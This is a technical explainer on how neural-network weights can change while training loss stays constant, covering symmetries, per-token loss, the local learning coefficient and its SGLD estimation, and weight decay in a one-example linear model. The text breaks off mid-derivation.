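# Changes inside a neural network that leave its loss unchanged

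## What can change in a network while its loss stays the same

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. During training, gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates that direction at each step from a small sample of the data. The loss typically falls steeply and then levels off, but learning often continues after that. The weights can keep changing for a long time, and this can alter the network's internal workings or its outputs on inputs outside the training data.

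Training loss is the average error on the examples used for training, and test loss is the average error on examples held out from training. A minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change can improve. In large networks, some small changes to the weights at a minimum usually leave the loss the same, unlike in the single-weight picture of a minimum as the bottom of a bowl, where any movement raises the loss.

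### Why the bottom is flat

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives about the smallest case, a linear model $\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ trained on one example, 1 + 1 = 2. The model fits perfectly when $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. This is one equation in two unknowns, so its solutions form a line. That line is the zero-loss set, the set of all weight settings at which the training loss is exactly zero. It runs in a flat direction, meaning one in which the loss does not change. Moving off the line raises the loss.

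The same count works for larger networks. If there are $k$ training examples with $m$ output numbers each, a perfect fit imposes $km$ equations on the $d$ weights. When $d$ exceeds $km$, one expects $d - km$ flat directions. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves that this is usually the case for networks with one output, and *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) extends the result to several outputs. The result can require an arbitrarily small change to the data, and the zero-loss set may be empty. The set can also be curved. For the loss $(y - x^2)^2$ it is a parabola, so weights moving along it have to keep changing direction.

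A shortage of training examples relative to weights does not explain flat directions in large language models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that such models predict), or 200 tokens for each weight. Such models also never fit their data perfectly. But redundancy can create flat directions even when data is plentiful. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) considers unlimited data from a "teacher" network and shows that a "student" with more hidden units than the task needs has a connected set of perfect solutions. In its experiment, the teacher had 4 hidden units and the students had 10, and all 50 students reached a loss below $10^{-16}$.

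Degeneracy is the general term for directions around a minimum in which the loss is flat or nearly flat. For example, the loss $w^4$ is nearly flat around its minimum at $w = 0$, where its second derivative is zero, even though the loss increases in both directions.

### Function, representation and mechanism

A network's function is its map from inputs to outputs. A representation is the pattern of activity in a hidden layer for a given input. The mechanism is how the network's parts compute the function. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, made up of components and the connections between them that together contribute to one behaviour.

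A network's hidden activity can change greatly while its function, and therefore its loss, stays the same. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied small networks of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. For each network, they measured how similar the hidden activity was for every pair of inputs, then correlated these tables of similarities between networks. Networks with exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated tables. One way to produce this difference is to add a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero, so that it has no effect on the output, then duplicate it and scale up its activity until it dominates the hidden layer.

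This proves that such networks exist, but not that training produces them. Theiss and colleagues also show that the freedom can disappear if we consider only the networks that compute the function with the smallest sum of squared weights. Under conditions that their worked examples meet, all of these networks have the same table of similarities. So how much we should expect representations to change while the function stays the same depends on whether anything in training pushes the weights toward small values.

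### Three kinds of change

Consider first a symmetry move. Take a ReLU unit with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 1, and change them to 2 and ½:

$$1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(1\cdot x) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2\cdot x) \quad\text{for every } x.$$

In a linear or ReLU network, doubling the weights and biases into a hidden layer and halving the weights out of it doubles the layer's activity but leaves the output unchanged. If the layer has no nonlinearity, a rotation $R$ of its activity can also be cancelled by the next weight matrix, since $W_2W_1 = (W_2R^{-1})(RW_1)$. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues these changes by architecture. ReLU layers allow reordering and positive rescaling of units but not arbitrary rotations, because the cut-off at zero acts on each unit separately. Attention heads, the components that carry information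 between positions in a text, allow a wider range of changes, since any invertible change of coordinates can cancel between a head's query and key matrices, and another between its value and output matrices. All these changes leave the function the same on every input, and arguably the mechanism too, since the network performs the same operations in different coordinates.

A network can also change its mechanism and keep its function everywhere. There are two ways to compute the larger of two numbers with one ReLU unit and a direct connection from the input:

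$$\max(a,b) \;=\; a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a) \;=\; b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

The hidden unit is active when $b$ is larger in the first formula, and when $a$ is larger in the second. Deleting the unit makes the first network always output $a$ and the second always output $b$. A network with both units can change gradually from one formula to the other, because any weighted average of the two, with weight $t$ on the first and $1-t$ on the second, also computes the maximum exactly. Any loss that depends only on outputs therefore stays constant along the whole path.

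The border between these two cases is a matter of judgement. Zhao and colleagues count any invertible transformation of the weights that preserves the loss as a symmetry, and the catalogue of Theiss and colleagues includes moves that, like the maximum example, exploit pairs of ReLU units with reversed incoming weights. Calling one move a change of coordinates and the other a change of mechanism depends on a test like the deletion above. A change of mechanism also requires some slack in the network. Zhao and colleagues report proofs that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks with the same function differ only by reordering and sign flips. Networks with spare units or ReLU activations can differ in more ways.

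The remaining case is a change of function that appears only off the training data. In Musat's model the weights (0, 2) and (1, 1) both fit the one training example:

$$0\cdot1 + 2\cdot1 \;=\; 1\cdot1 + 1\cdot1 \;=\; 2, \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0\cdot3 + 2\cdot1 = 2 \;\neq\; 1\cdot3 + 1\cdot1 = 4.$$

Theiss and colleagues used gradient descent to train two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They obtained six distinct solutions in two families. All six solve the task, but the two families compute different functions on inputs that lie between the four that define it.

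### Which loss is constant

All the changes in the table leave the training loss exactly the same, but they differ in what else they preserve. The last column gives the sum of squared weights, which a standard weight penalty adds to the loss.

| Move | Inputs with a changed output | Test loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit from weights (1, 1) to (2, ½) | none | same | 2 → 4.25 |
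| Rotation of a linear hidden layer | none | same | same |
| Maximum: first formula to an even blend | none | same | 2 → 1 (outgoing weights only) |
| Addition: (0, 2) to (1, 1) | all with $x_1 \neq x_2$ | falls | 4 → 2 |

The test loss in the last row falls only if the test examples include unequal numbers. If every training and test example adds a number to itself, (0, 2) and (1, 1) are both perfect on both sets, and their outputs differ only out of distribution, on pairs of unequal numbers. A flat test curve therefore doesn't rule out changes in how the network handles kinds of input that the test set lacks.

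With a weight penalty, training minimizes the training loss plus a coefficient times the sum of squared weights. This combined objective can fall steadily while the training loss stays level. The penalty also keeps the weights slightly away from the zero-loss set, so in practice the training loss is constant only to within a margin that shrinks as the coefficient does.

When the squared error is above zero, a network can also get better on some training examples and worse on others by the same total, leaving the loss unchanged. This can't happen at zero error, where every training output is fixed. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) raise this as an obstacle to inferring anything about a network's function from its average loss. They propose a "behavioral loss", the mean squared difference between the outputs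 of an altered network and the original on the same data. It is zero only if the two networks agree on every input in the data set.

### What per-token loss adds, and what it misses

An easier remedy for a language model is to look at the loss on each token before averaging. This loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. If one token's loss falls by 0.3 and another's rises by 0.3, the average stays the same, but the per-token losses show both changes.

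Such opposite movements are common. *Rho-1* (2024) tracked about 320,000 held-out tokens through pretraining: 26% showed a notable fall in loss, 51% were low throughout, and 12% rose. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measure the cancellation directly. Writing $\Delta\ell_i$ for the change in the loss on token $i$ between two points in training, they define the cancelled share as

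$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta\ell_i\right|}.$$

$D$ is 0 when the loss on every token changes in the same direction and 1 when the changes cancel completely. In models with 14 to 472 million weights, $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 during an early part of training, when the average loss began improving much more slowly. Over the same period, the average size of a token's change in loss fell only from 0.75 to 0.5. Multiplying this size by the uncancelled share, $1 - D$, gives a net change of 0.375 before and 0.025 after. The slowdown came mostly from cancellation, because the loss on individual tokens was still changing by two thirds as much as before.

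Averaging loss over tokens can also hide sudden drops, even when no increases cancel them out. Wang and colleagues, across more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion weights, found that the loss on a single token tends to stay on a plateau, drop within a short interval and flatten again. Different tokens drop at different times, so the average loss follows a smooth curve. Both studies show how much an average can conceal, but neither is a pure case of change at constant loss, because the average loss was not strictly constant. A change in a single token's loss also does not always mean that the network has reorganized, as *Rho-1* found that the losses of many tokens fluctuated widely with little overall change.

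Per-token loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. If a model keeps the probability of "Paris", the correct word, at 0.7 but moves the remaining 0.3 from "Lyon" to "London", its function changes while the loss on that token stays at 0.36. Comparing full output distributions would reveal this change, as would measuring the loss on a passage where "Lyon" follows the same context. Comparing outputs cannot detect a symmetry move or a change of mechanism that preserves the function, because the outputs, and therefore the losses, are identical on every text. Detecting those changes requires examining activations or weights, or intervening on parts of the network. If the function changes only on inputs outside the data, per-token losses won't show it until someone evaluates the model on text where the change affects the loss.

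### What still moves the weights

Musat proves that, for smooth networks away from singular points, the gradient of the training loss near the zero-loss set points almost straight back toward the set, so it barely moves the weights along it. Weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero, does move them along it. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) shows that when weight decay is weak, training first settles where the loss gradient vanishes and then drifts slowly through that region toward smaller weights. SGD noise, which comes from computing each step on a sample of the data, can also push the weights along flat directions wherever the sampled examples still leave some error to correct. The local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how degenerate the loss is around a given setting of the weights, is a proposed way to detect the resulting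 changes.

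## The local learning coefficient, worked out in a network small enough to solve

The local learning coefficient describes how much room there is around a minimum. Take weights $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss, draw a small ball around them, and collect all the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Call the volume of this region $V(\varepsilon)$. It shrinks as the tolerance shrinks, and the LLC is the power of $\varepsilon$ that governs how fast. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, took the idea from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same function. The loss $L$ in the definition is the population loss, meaning the average over unlimited data from the same source as the training set. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero,

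$$V(\varepsilon) \;\approx\; c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the LLC, $m$ is a positive whole number called the multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant. When $m = 1$, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$.

For an ordinary bowl in $d$ dimensions, the loss rises from its minimum as $\frac12\sum_i h_i x_i^2$, where $x_i$ is the distance moved in direction $i$ and $h_i > 0$ is the curvature (second derivative) in that direction. The low-loss region is an ellipsoid with half-widths $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/h_i}$, so its volume is proportional to

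$$\prod_{i=1}^{d}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{h_i}} \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon^{d/2}}{\sqrt{h_1h_2\cdots h_d}}.$$

The LLC is therefore $d/2$. A steeper bowl has a smaller $c$ but the same LLC. If the loss depends on only $r$ of the $d$ directions, the LLC is $r/2$.

Losses with other shapes give other powers of $\varepsilon$. The loss $w^4$ stays below $\varepsilon$ on an interval of width $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so its LLC is 1/4. The loss $u^2v^2$ is zero on two crossing lines. It stays below $\varepsilon$ on an area of $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon)$ within the square where $u$ and $v$ lie between −1 and 1. Its LLC is 1/2, and $m = 2$ because the crossing produces the logarithm.

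### Why a Bayesian posterior favours a low LLC

A Bayesian learner doesn't pick one setting of the weights. It starts with a prior probability for every setting and multiplies each by how well that setting predicts the $n$ training examples. With a loss equal to the average negative log probability of the data, this factor is $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n$ is the training loss. The factor suppresses weights whose loss is more than about $1/n$ above the minimum. The volume that survives near $w^*$ is thus about $V(1/n)$, or $n^{-\lambda}$ up to logarithms. The negative logarithm of the total posterior weight near $w^*$, before normalization, is the local free energy:

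$$F_n \;=\; n\,L_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1).$$

*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives the expansion in this form for the whole space of weights. Lau and colleagues' local version requires extra conditions, including that $w^*$ be at least as degenerate as any nearby point with the same loss, and that all the best-fitting weights near $w^*$ make the same predictions.

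If two regions have equal loss, the one with the lower LLC has lower free energy and so more posterior probability. For LLCs of 2 and 3/2, with $m=1$ for both, the ratio of their probabilities grows as $\sqrt{n}$, which is a factor of 100 at 10,000 examples, apart from a constant. A small difference in loss can cancel this advantage. At the same $n$, the LLC terms in the free energy differ by $\tfrac12\log 10{,}000 \approx 4.6$, and an average training loss lower by only 0.00046 would offset that.

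A low LLC also does not have to mean a simple function. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight,

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8)f_2(x),$$

in which $f_1$ is the identity and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. Near $w=1$, where the model computes the identity, the loss is quadratic and the LLC is 1/2. Near $w=0$, where it computes the lookup table, the loss grows as $w^{16}$ and the LLC is 1/16. The posterior favours the lookup table if the data fit both equally well. The LLC measures how precisely this particular model must set its weights to get a result, and the same function can cost more or less in another model. The preference for low LLC is also a theorem about Bayesian learning only. Lau and colleagues suspect that it carries over to SGD but do not prove it.

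### Two matrices whose product is zero

A small linear network shows how the LLC can vary between networks that compute the same function. The network multiplies two inputs by a 2×2 matrix $A$ to get two hidden activities, then multiplies those by a 2×2 matrix $B$ to get two outputs. Suppose the correct output is always zero. If the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, the squared-error loss is

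$$L(A,B) = \|BA\|^2,$$

the sum of the squared entries of the product. The network is perfect exactly when $BA = 0$. The working that follows applies the definition directly and does not come from a published source.

At a point where $A = 0$ and $B$ is invertible, $B$ stays invertible under small changes, so $\|BA\|^2$ lies between two positive multiples of $\|A\|^2$ nearby. Keeping the loss below $\varepsilon$ therefore confines the four entries of $A$ to within about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of zero but leaves the four entries of $B$ free. The volume of this low-loss region scales as $(\sqrt\varepsilon)^4 = \varepsilon^2$, so the LLC is 2. The same argument with $A$ and $B$ swapped gives an LLC of 2 where $A$ is invertible and $B = 0$.

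The product can also vanish when both matrices have rank one. In that case $A$ sends every input onto a single line, and $B$ erases exactly that line. An example, with small changes $a_i$ and $b_i$ added, is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1+a_1 & a_2\\ a_3 & a_4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} b_1 & b_2\\ b_3 & 1+b_4\end{pmatrix},\qquad BA = \begin{pmatrix} u & q\\ v & s\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying out gives

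$$\begin{aligned}
u &= b_1(1+a_1)+b_2a_3, & v &= b_3(1+a_1)+(1+b_4)a_3,\\
s &= b_3a_2+(1+b_4)a_4, & q &= b_1a_2+b_2a_4.
\end{aligned}$$

To first order, $u$ is $b_1$, $v$ is $b_3 + a_3$ and $s$ is $a_4$. These three can vary independently, so they can serve as coordinates in place of $b_1$, $b_3$ and $a_4$. One might expect $q$ to add a fourth condition, but substitution shows that it depends on the other three:

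$$q = \frac{a_2}{1+a_1}\,u + \frac{b_2}{1+b_4}\,s - \frac{a_2b_2}{(1+a_1)(1+b_4)}\,v.$$

When $u$, $v$ and $s$ are zero, $q$ is also zero. Otherwise $q$ is small compared with them, because $a_2$ and $b_2$ are small. So near this point the loss behaves like $u^2+v^2+s^2$ and doesn't depend on the other five coordinates. The volume scales as $\varepsilon^{3/2}$, so the LLC is 3/2.

Published formulas agree. Statisticians know this network as reduced-rank regression, and *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) credits Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005) with the learning coefficient for every combination of layer sizes and target rank. That coefficient is the smallest LLC among all the best solutions. Aoyagi later extended the result to linear networks of any depth. For three layers of width 2 and a target of rank zero, the extended formula, as Lau and colleagues state it, reduces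 to

$$\lambda = \tfrac12(2\cdot2+2\cdot2+2\cdot2) - \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{2+2+2}{2}\right)^2 = 6 - 4.5 = \tfrac32.$$

This confirms the 3/2 but doesn't cover the points with the higher value. For those, we can use *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024), which treats the same 2×2 case as an example. The paper finds that the solutions of $BA=0$ form three pieces, which take 4, 4 and 3 independent conditions to specify. At typical points of each piece, the loss rises quadratically in every direction that leaves the piece, so the local learning coefficient is half the number of conditions. This gives 2, 2 and 3/2, as above.

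| Weights | What happens to the input | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| $A=0$, $B$ invertible | the first layer erases it | 2 |
| $A$ invertible, $B=0$ | the hidden layer keeps all of it, and the second layer erases it | 2 |
| both of rank one, $BA=0$ | the first layer keeps one direction, and the second erases that direction | 3/2 |

All three networks output zero for every input, so one function can have different LLCs. Networks with the same LLC can also have very different hidden layers. The LLC is 2 in both of the first two rows, but the hidden layer is always inactive in the first network and retains the whole input in the second. Adding activity to the hidden layer would change the output of the first network but not the second.

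The network can also move between these solutions while the loss stays at zero. One path starts with $A=0$ and $B$ equal to the identity matrix. The first diagonal entry of $B$ shrinks to zero, then the first diagonal entry of $A$ grows to one. Next, the remaining diagonal entry of $B$ shrinks to zero, and finally the second diagonal entry of $A$ grows. The product of the two matrices is exactly zero throughout. The LLC is 2 at the start, drops to 3/2 when $B$ loses rank, and returns to 2 when $A$ becomes invertible. These changes are abrupt. The LLC is still 2 when the first diagonal entry of $B$ is 0.001, and becomes 3/2 only when that entry reaches zero.

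At the moment of the drop, $A$ is zero and $B$ has rank one. Only two directions have curvature there, so counting 1/2 for each gives 1, while the LLC is 3/2. In suitable coordinates the loss is $p^2+q^2+t^2(u^2+v^2)$, where $t$ measures how far $B$ is from rank one, the other letters stand for the entries of $A$, and three further directions are free. The squares $p^2$ and $q^2$ contribute 1/2 each, and the last term contributes another 1/2 even though its second derivatives are zero at the minimum. Half the number of curved directions is therefore only a lower bound on the LLC. When both matrices are zero, every second derivative of the loss is zero, but the LLC is still 3/2.

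### Why movement along a symmetry cannot show

Suppose a smooth, smoothly invertible change of coordinates carries one region of weights to another and keeps the loss of every point the same. Then corresponding points have the same LLC. In the proof of Lau and colleagues, such a map stretches volumes by a factor that, near any point, lies between two positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The low-loss volumes in the two regions therefore satisfy

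$$c_1V(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\widetilde V(\varepsilon)\;\le\;c_2V(\varepsilon).$$

A constant factor doesn't change the power of $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ and $m$ stay the same. The argument relies on the limit of small $\varepsilon$, because the volume at any fixed tolerance can change.

The LLC therefore can't detect the symmetry moves described in the previous section, such as doubling the weights into a ReLU layer and halving the weights out of it, or rotating a linear hidden layer. A flat direction lowers the LLC, but moving the network along a symmetry doesn't change it. If training noise rotated a linear network's representations for a million steps, the exact LLC would stay the same.

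The same theorem explains why the first two rows of the table share a value. Replacing $(A,B)$ with $(B^{\mathsf T},A^{\mathsf T})$, where $\mathsf T$ exchanges rows and columns, changes the product to $(BA)^{\mathsf T}$. Its entries have the same sum of squares, so the loss is the same for every choice of weights. This map turns a network that erases the input in its first layer into one that erases it in its second. The LLC can therefore stay the same when the network's mechanism changes, as well as when only the coordinates change.

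### Estimating the LLC by sampling

For most networks nobody can calculate the exact LLC. Lau and colleagues estimate it by disturbing the trained weights at random and recording how much the loss rises. Their estimator is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\bigr),$$

with the average taken over weights drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right).$$

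The number $\beta$, usually $1/\log n$, controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The localization strength $\gamma$ keeps the samples near $w^*$.

We can see why this recovers the LLC by ignoring $\gamma$ and assuming $V(\varepsilon)$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$. The volume at height $\varepsilon$ above the minimum is then proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$, and sampling weights it by $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$. The average height is therefore $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and multiplying it by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$.

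Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) supplies the samples. Starting from $w^*$, each step of size $\eta$ computes the loss gradient on a small batch of data and moves the weights by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\Bigl(-n\beta\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma(w^*-w)\Bigr) + \text{Gaussian noise of variance }\eta.$$

The gradient moves the weights toward lower loss, the middle term pulls them back toward $w^*$, and the noise spreads them through the surrounding region. After discarding the early steps, we average the loss over the rest. Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting. If the steps are too small or too few, the weights don't explore enough of the region and the estimate is too low. Steps that are too large make the estimate too high or cause the run to diverge.

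### What the estimate counts

Suppose the sampler works perfectly and the loss near $w^*$ is quadratic with curvatures $h_i$. The sampling distribution is then Gaussian, with variance $1/(n\beta h_i+\gamma)$ in direction $i$. That direction raises the average loss by half its curvature times its variance, and so

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{n\beta h_i}{n\beta h_i+\gamma}.$$

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) proves a more general result that allows for a slope at $w^*$ and reduces to this one at a minimum. Apart from the factor of one half, the sum is MacKay's effective dimension, an older statistical quantity that *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) discusses as a measure of a network's local complexity.

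A direction contributes almost 1/2 to the estimated LLC if its curvature is far above $\gamma/(n\beta)$, 1/4 if its curvature equals $\gamma/(n\beta)$, and almost nothing if its curvature is far below. In the exact LLC of a quadratic loss, every curved direction contributes 1/2, however slight the curvature. The estimate can therefore change when curvatures cross $\gamma/(n\beta)$, even though the exact LLC stays the same.

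Rescaling is enough to cause this. Take a linear network with one hidden unit, incoming weight $a$ and outgoing weight $b$, trained to reproduce an input of variance one. Its loss is $(ab-1)^2$. At every solution $ab=1$ there is one flat direction and one with curvature $2(a^2+b^2)$, and the exact LLC is 1/2. Now set $\gamma = n\beta$, so that the threshold is 1, and make both large enough for the samples to stay close to the solution:

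| Weights $(a,b)$ | Curvature | Predicted estimate | Exact LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| (2, ½) | 8.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| (10, 0.1) | 200.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The network computes the same function in all three rows. In this network, a process that only shrank the sum of squared weights would lower the estimate, and an observer might mistake the drop for a simplification of the network's mechanism.

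A smaller $\gamma$ lowers the threshold and makes such movements fainter, but it also lets the samples spread farther in flat directions, to a distance of about $1/\sqrt\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, that distance can be as large as the weights, and the quadratic approximation may no longer hold over the region explored. The formula is best read as a guide to what affects the estimate, not as a prediction of its value in a large network.

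In Cai's experiments, the estimate depended strongly on the localization radius $1/\sqrt\gamma$. Cai used the loss $u^2v^2$, whose exact LLC is 1/2, and set $n\beta$ to 10,000. Even with the true minimum loss supplied, the estimate was about 0.39 for radii from 1 to 50, 0.33 at a radius of 0.2, and 1.73 at 0.05. The estimate at 0.05 was too high because the small radius held the samples near a starting point that was not a minimum. The shortfall at large radii comes from the logarithm in the volume. Differentiating the area formula given earlier gives a power of 0.41 at a tolerance of 1/10,000, and the power approaches 0.5 only very slowly as the tolerance shrinks.

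Cai studied small image classifiers using a related estimator based on the variance of the loss. Partway through training, the average estimate for the same networks was 65 with the smallest radius and 840 with a radius eight times larger. The estimates still dropped early and rose later in 19 of 20 combinations of training run and radius. Comparing estimates made with the same settings can therefore be informative even when their absolute values are not.

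Checkpoints taken during training raise another problem, because they are rarely at a minimum. If the loss near $w^*$ is a plain slope with gradient $g$ and no curvature, Cai's calculation gives an estimate of

$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{(n\beta)^2\|g\|^2}{\gamma}.$$

If the slope is steep, the samples move downhill to a loss below the starting value, and the estimate becomes negative. An exact LLC is never negative, so the error is easy to spot. A moderate slope is harder to notice because it may lower the estimate but leave it positive and apparently normal.

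### How close the estimates come

Deep linear networks offer the best test because Aoyagi's formula gives the exact coefficient for each one. Lau and colleagues built more than 500 such networks at random, with about 1,000 to 100 million weights and up to 40 hidden layers. Across the whole range, the estimates closely followed the exact values, both at weights constructed to be perfect and at weights found by SGD. But the experimenters chose separate sampler settings for each size range and discarded the first 90% of every run. Some runs diverged and produced no estimate.

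The comparison is also inexact because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all perfect solutions, while the estimator measures the LLC at one of them. Lau and colleagues did not expect the values to differ much between solutions but could not be certain. They do differ in the 2×2 network, where the LLC at $A=0$ with $B$ invertible is 2 but the formula gives 3/2. The close agreement between the estimates and the formula suggests that such differences were small in the networks they sampled.

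No exact values are available for deep nonlinear networks, so Furman and Lau (2024) compared SGLD with a slower sampler in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. The slower sampler uses the full data set at each step and corrects its numerical errors. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two gave nearly identical estimates for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This supports SGLD, but both methods share the same $\beta$ and finite resolution. Furman and Lau accept that accuracy in linear networks does not establish accuracy in nonlinear ones.

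They also tested rescaling, multiplying one ReLU layer and dividing the next by factors that spanned eight orders of magnitude. The estimate did not change beyond statistical error. But to make the sampling feasible, they gave each layer its own step size, set by hand from the known rescaling factor. In an ordinary training run, nobody knows the right correction in advance. By the formula above, even perfect sampling would give a lower estimate if rescaling pushed a relevant curvature below $\gamma/(n\beta)$.

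The same threshold matters when interpreting estimates from trained networks. Lau and colleagues estimated an LLC of about 1,000 for a ReLU classifier of handwritten digits with 1.86 million weights, far below half the number of weights. With their 60,000 examples, $\gamma=100$ and the usual $\beta$, the threshold is a curvature of about 0.018. The threshold for the larger deep linear networks was near 0.000014, over a thousand times lower. The estimate of 1,000 may therefore leave out many slightly curved directions.

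Relative LLC estimates were more informative in their experiments with ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish those runs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Each comparison kept the sampler settings fixed, which removed one source of difference. The estimate can therefore distinguish networks with the same training loss, but these results don't establish whether the networks' exact LLCs differ or whether some curvatures merely fell below the threshold.

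### When equal loss hides different functions

The LLC depends on the weights only through their average loss. As the previous section noted, Bushnaq and colleagues object that networks with equal average loss can compute different functions when they do not fit the data perfectly. A model with one weight $\theta$ makes the problem concrete. Let it output $\cos\theta$ on one example and $\sin\theta$ on another, and let both targets be zero. The average squared error is

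$$\tfrac12(\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta)=\tfrac12$$

for every $\theta$. Moving the weight changes both outputs but never the loss, so the LLC is 0, as if the weight had no effect at all. This case violates the condition that equally good weights make the same predictions, so the free-energy formula does not cover it. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable their version of that condition is for real data.

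Bushnaq and colleagues propose computing the LLC from their behavioral loss, which compares outputs with those of the original network. For the model above, this loss is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(\cos\theta-\cos\theta^*)^2+(\sin\theta-\sin\theta^*)^2\bigr]\;\approx\;\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^2,$$

and the LLC becomes 1/2. Weights now count as free only if changing them preserves every output on the data set, so the behavioral LLC is never lower than the ordinary one. The substitution also deals with unfinished training. The original network always has a behavioral loss of zero, which makes any checkpoint a minimum. It does not make the measure sensitive to mechanism, since the three 2×2 solutions still have the values 2, 2 and 3/2.

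They also doubt that the limit of zero tolerance suits real networks, which contain leftover noise from training that one may want to ignore. Their alternative is to measure the power at a chosen tolerance,

$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = \frac{d\log V(\varepsilon)}{d\log\varepsilon},$$

and to take twice its value under the behavioral loss as the network's effective number of parameters. For the loss $c^2w^2+w^4$ with small $c$, this power is near 1/4 at larger tolerances, where the quartic term dominates, and near 1/2 at very small ones. Equating the two terms puts the crossover at a loss of about $c^4$, not at the $c^{1/4}$ printed in their paper. With $c=0.1$ that is 0.0001, so whether the quadratic term counts depends on whether differences of that size matter. Bushnaq and colleagues leave the choice of tolerance open and suggest, for networks trained from different random starts, using the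 variation between those networks as a guide.

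## Weight decay after a perfect fit: a linear model with one training example

The addition model from the opening section is small enough to solve by hand. Musat trained its two weights on the single example 1 + 1 = 2, starting from (−1, 1). The weights quickly reached about (0, 2), which fits the example, and then moved along the zero-loss line to about (1, 1), where the model adds any two numbers correctly. The training loss was very low after about 10 steps, but the test loss on random sums took a few hundred steps to become low. This is a small case of grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data.

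With a weight penalty of strength $\lambda$, training minimizes

$$(w_1+w_2-2)^2+\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, with time equal to the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Under gradient flow, each weight changes at the rate $\dot w_i=-2(w_1+w_2-2)-2\lambda w_i$. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives separate equations for the sum $s=w_1+w_2$ and the difference $q=w_2-w_1$:

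$$\dot s = 8-(4+2\lambda)\,s,\qquad \dot q=-2\lambda\,q.$$

The sum of the two weights starts at 0 and approaches $4/(2+\lambda)$ at rate $4+2\lambda$. Their difference starts at 2 and decays at rate $2\lambda$. Without weight decay, the difference would stay at 2 and the weights would stop at (0, 2).

| $\lambda$ | Time for the sum to halve its distance to the final value | Time for the difference to halve | Final value of each weight | Final training loss, without the penalty |
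|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 35 | 0.995 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 3.5 | 0.952 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 1.7 | 0.909 | 0.033 |

The last column comes from the gap of $2\lambda/(2+\lambda)$ that the penalty leaves between the sum and 2. The loss is the square of this gap. Since the equation for the sum does not involve the difference, the training loss settles at this value early. At $\lambda=0.01$ it changes by less than $10^{-10}$ after time 5, when the difference is still 1.81 and the weights are near (0.09, 1.90). The penalty falls by about half during the rest of the slide.

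The test loss does register the slide. If the test inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, the expected squared error is

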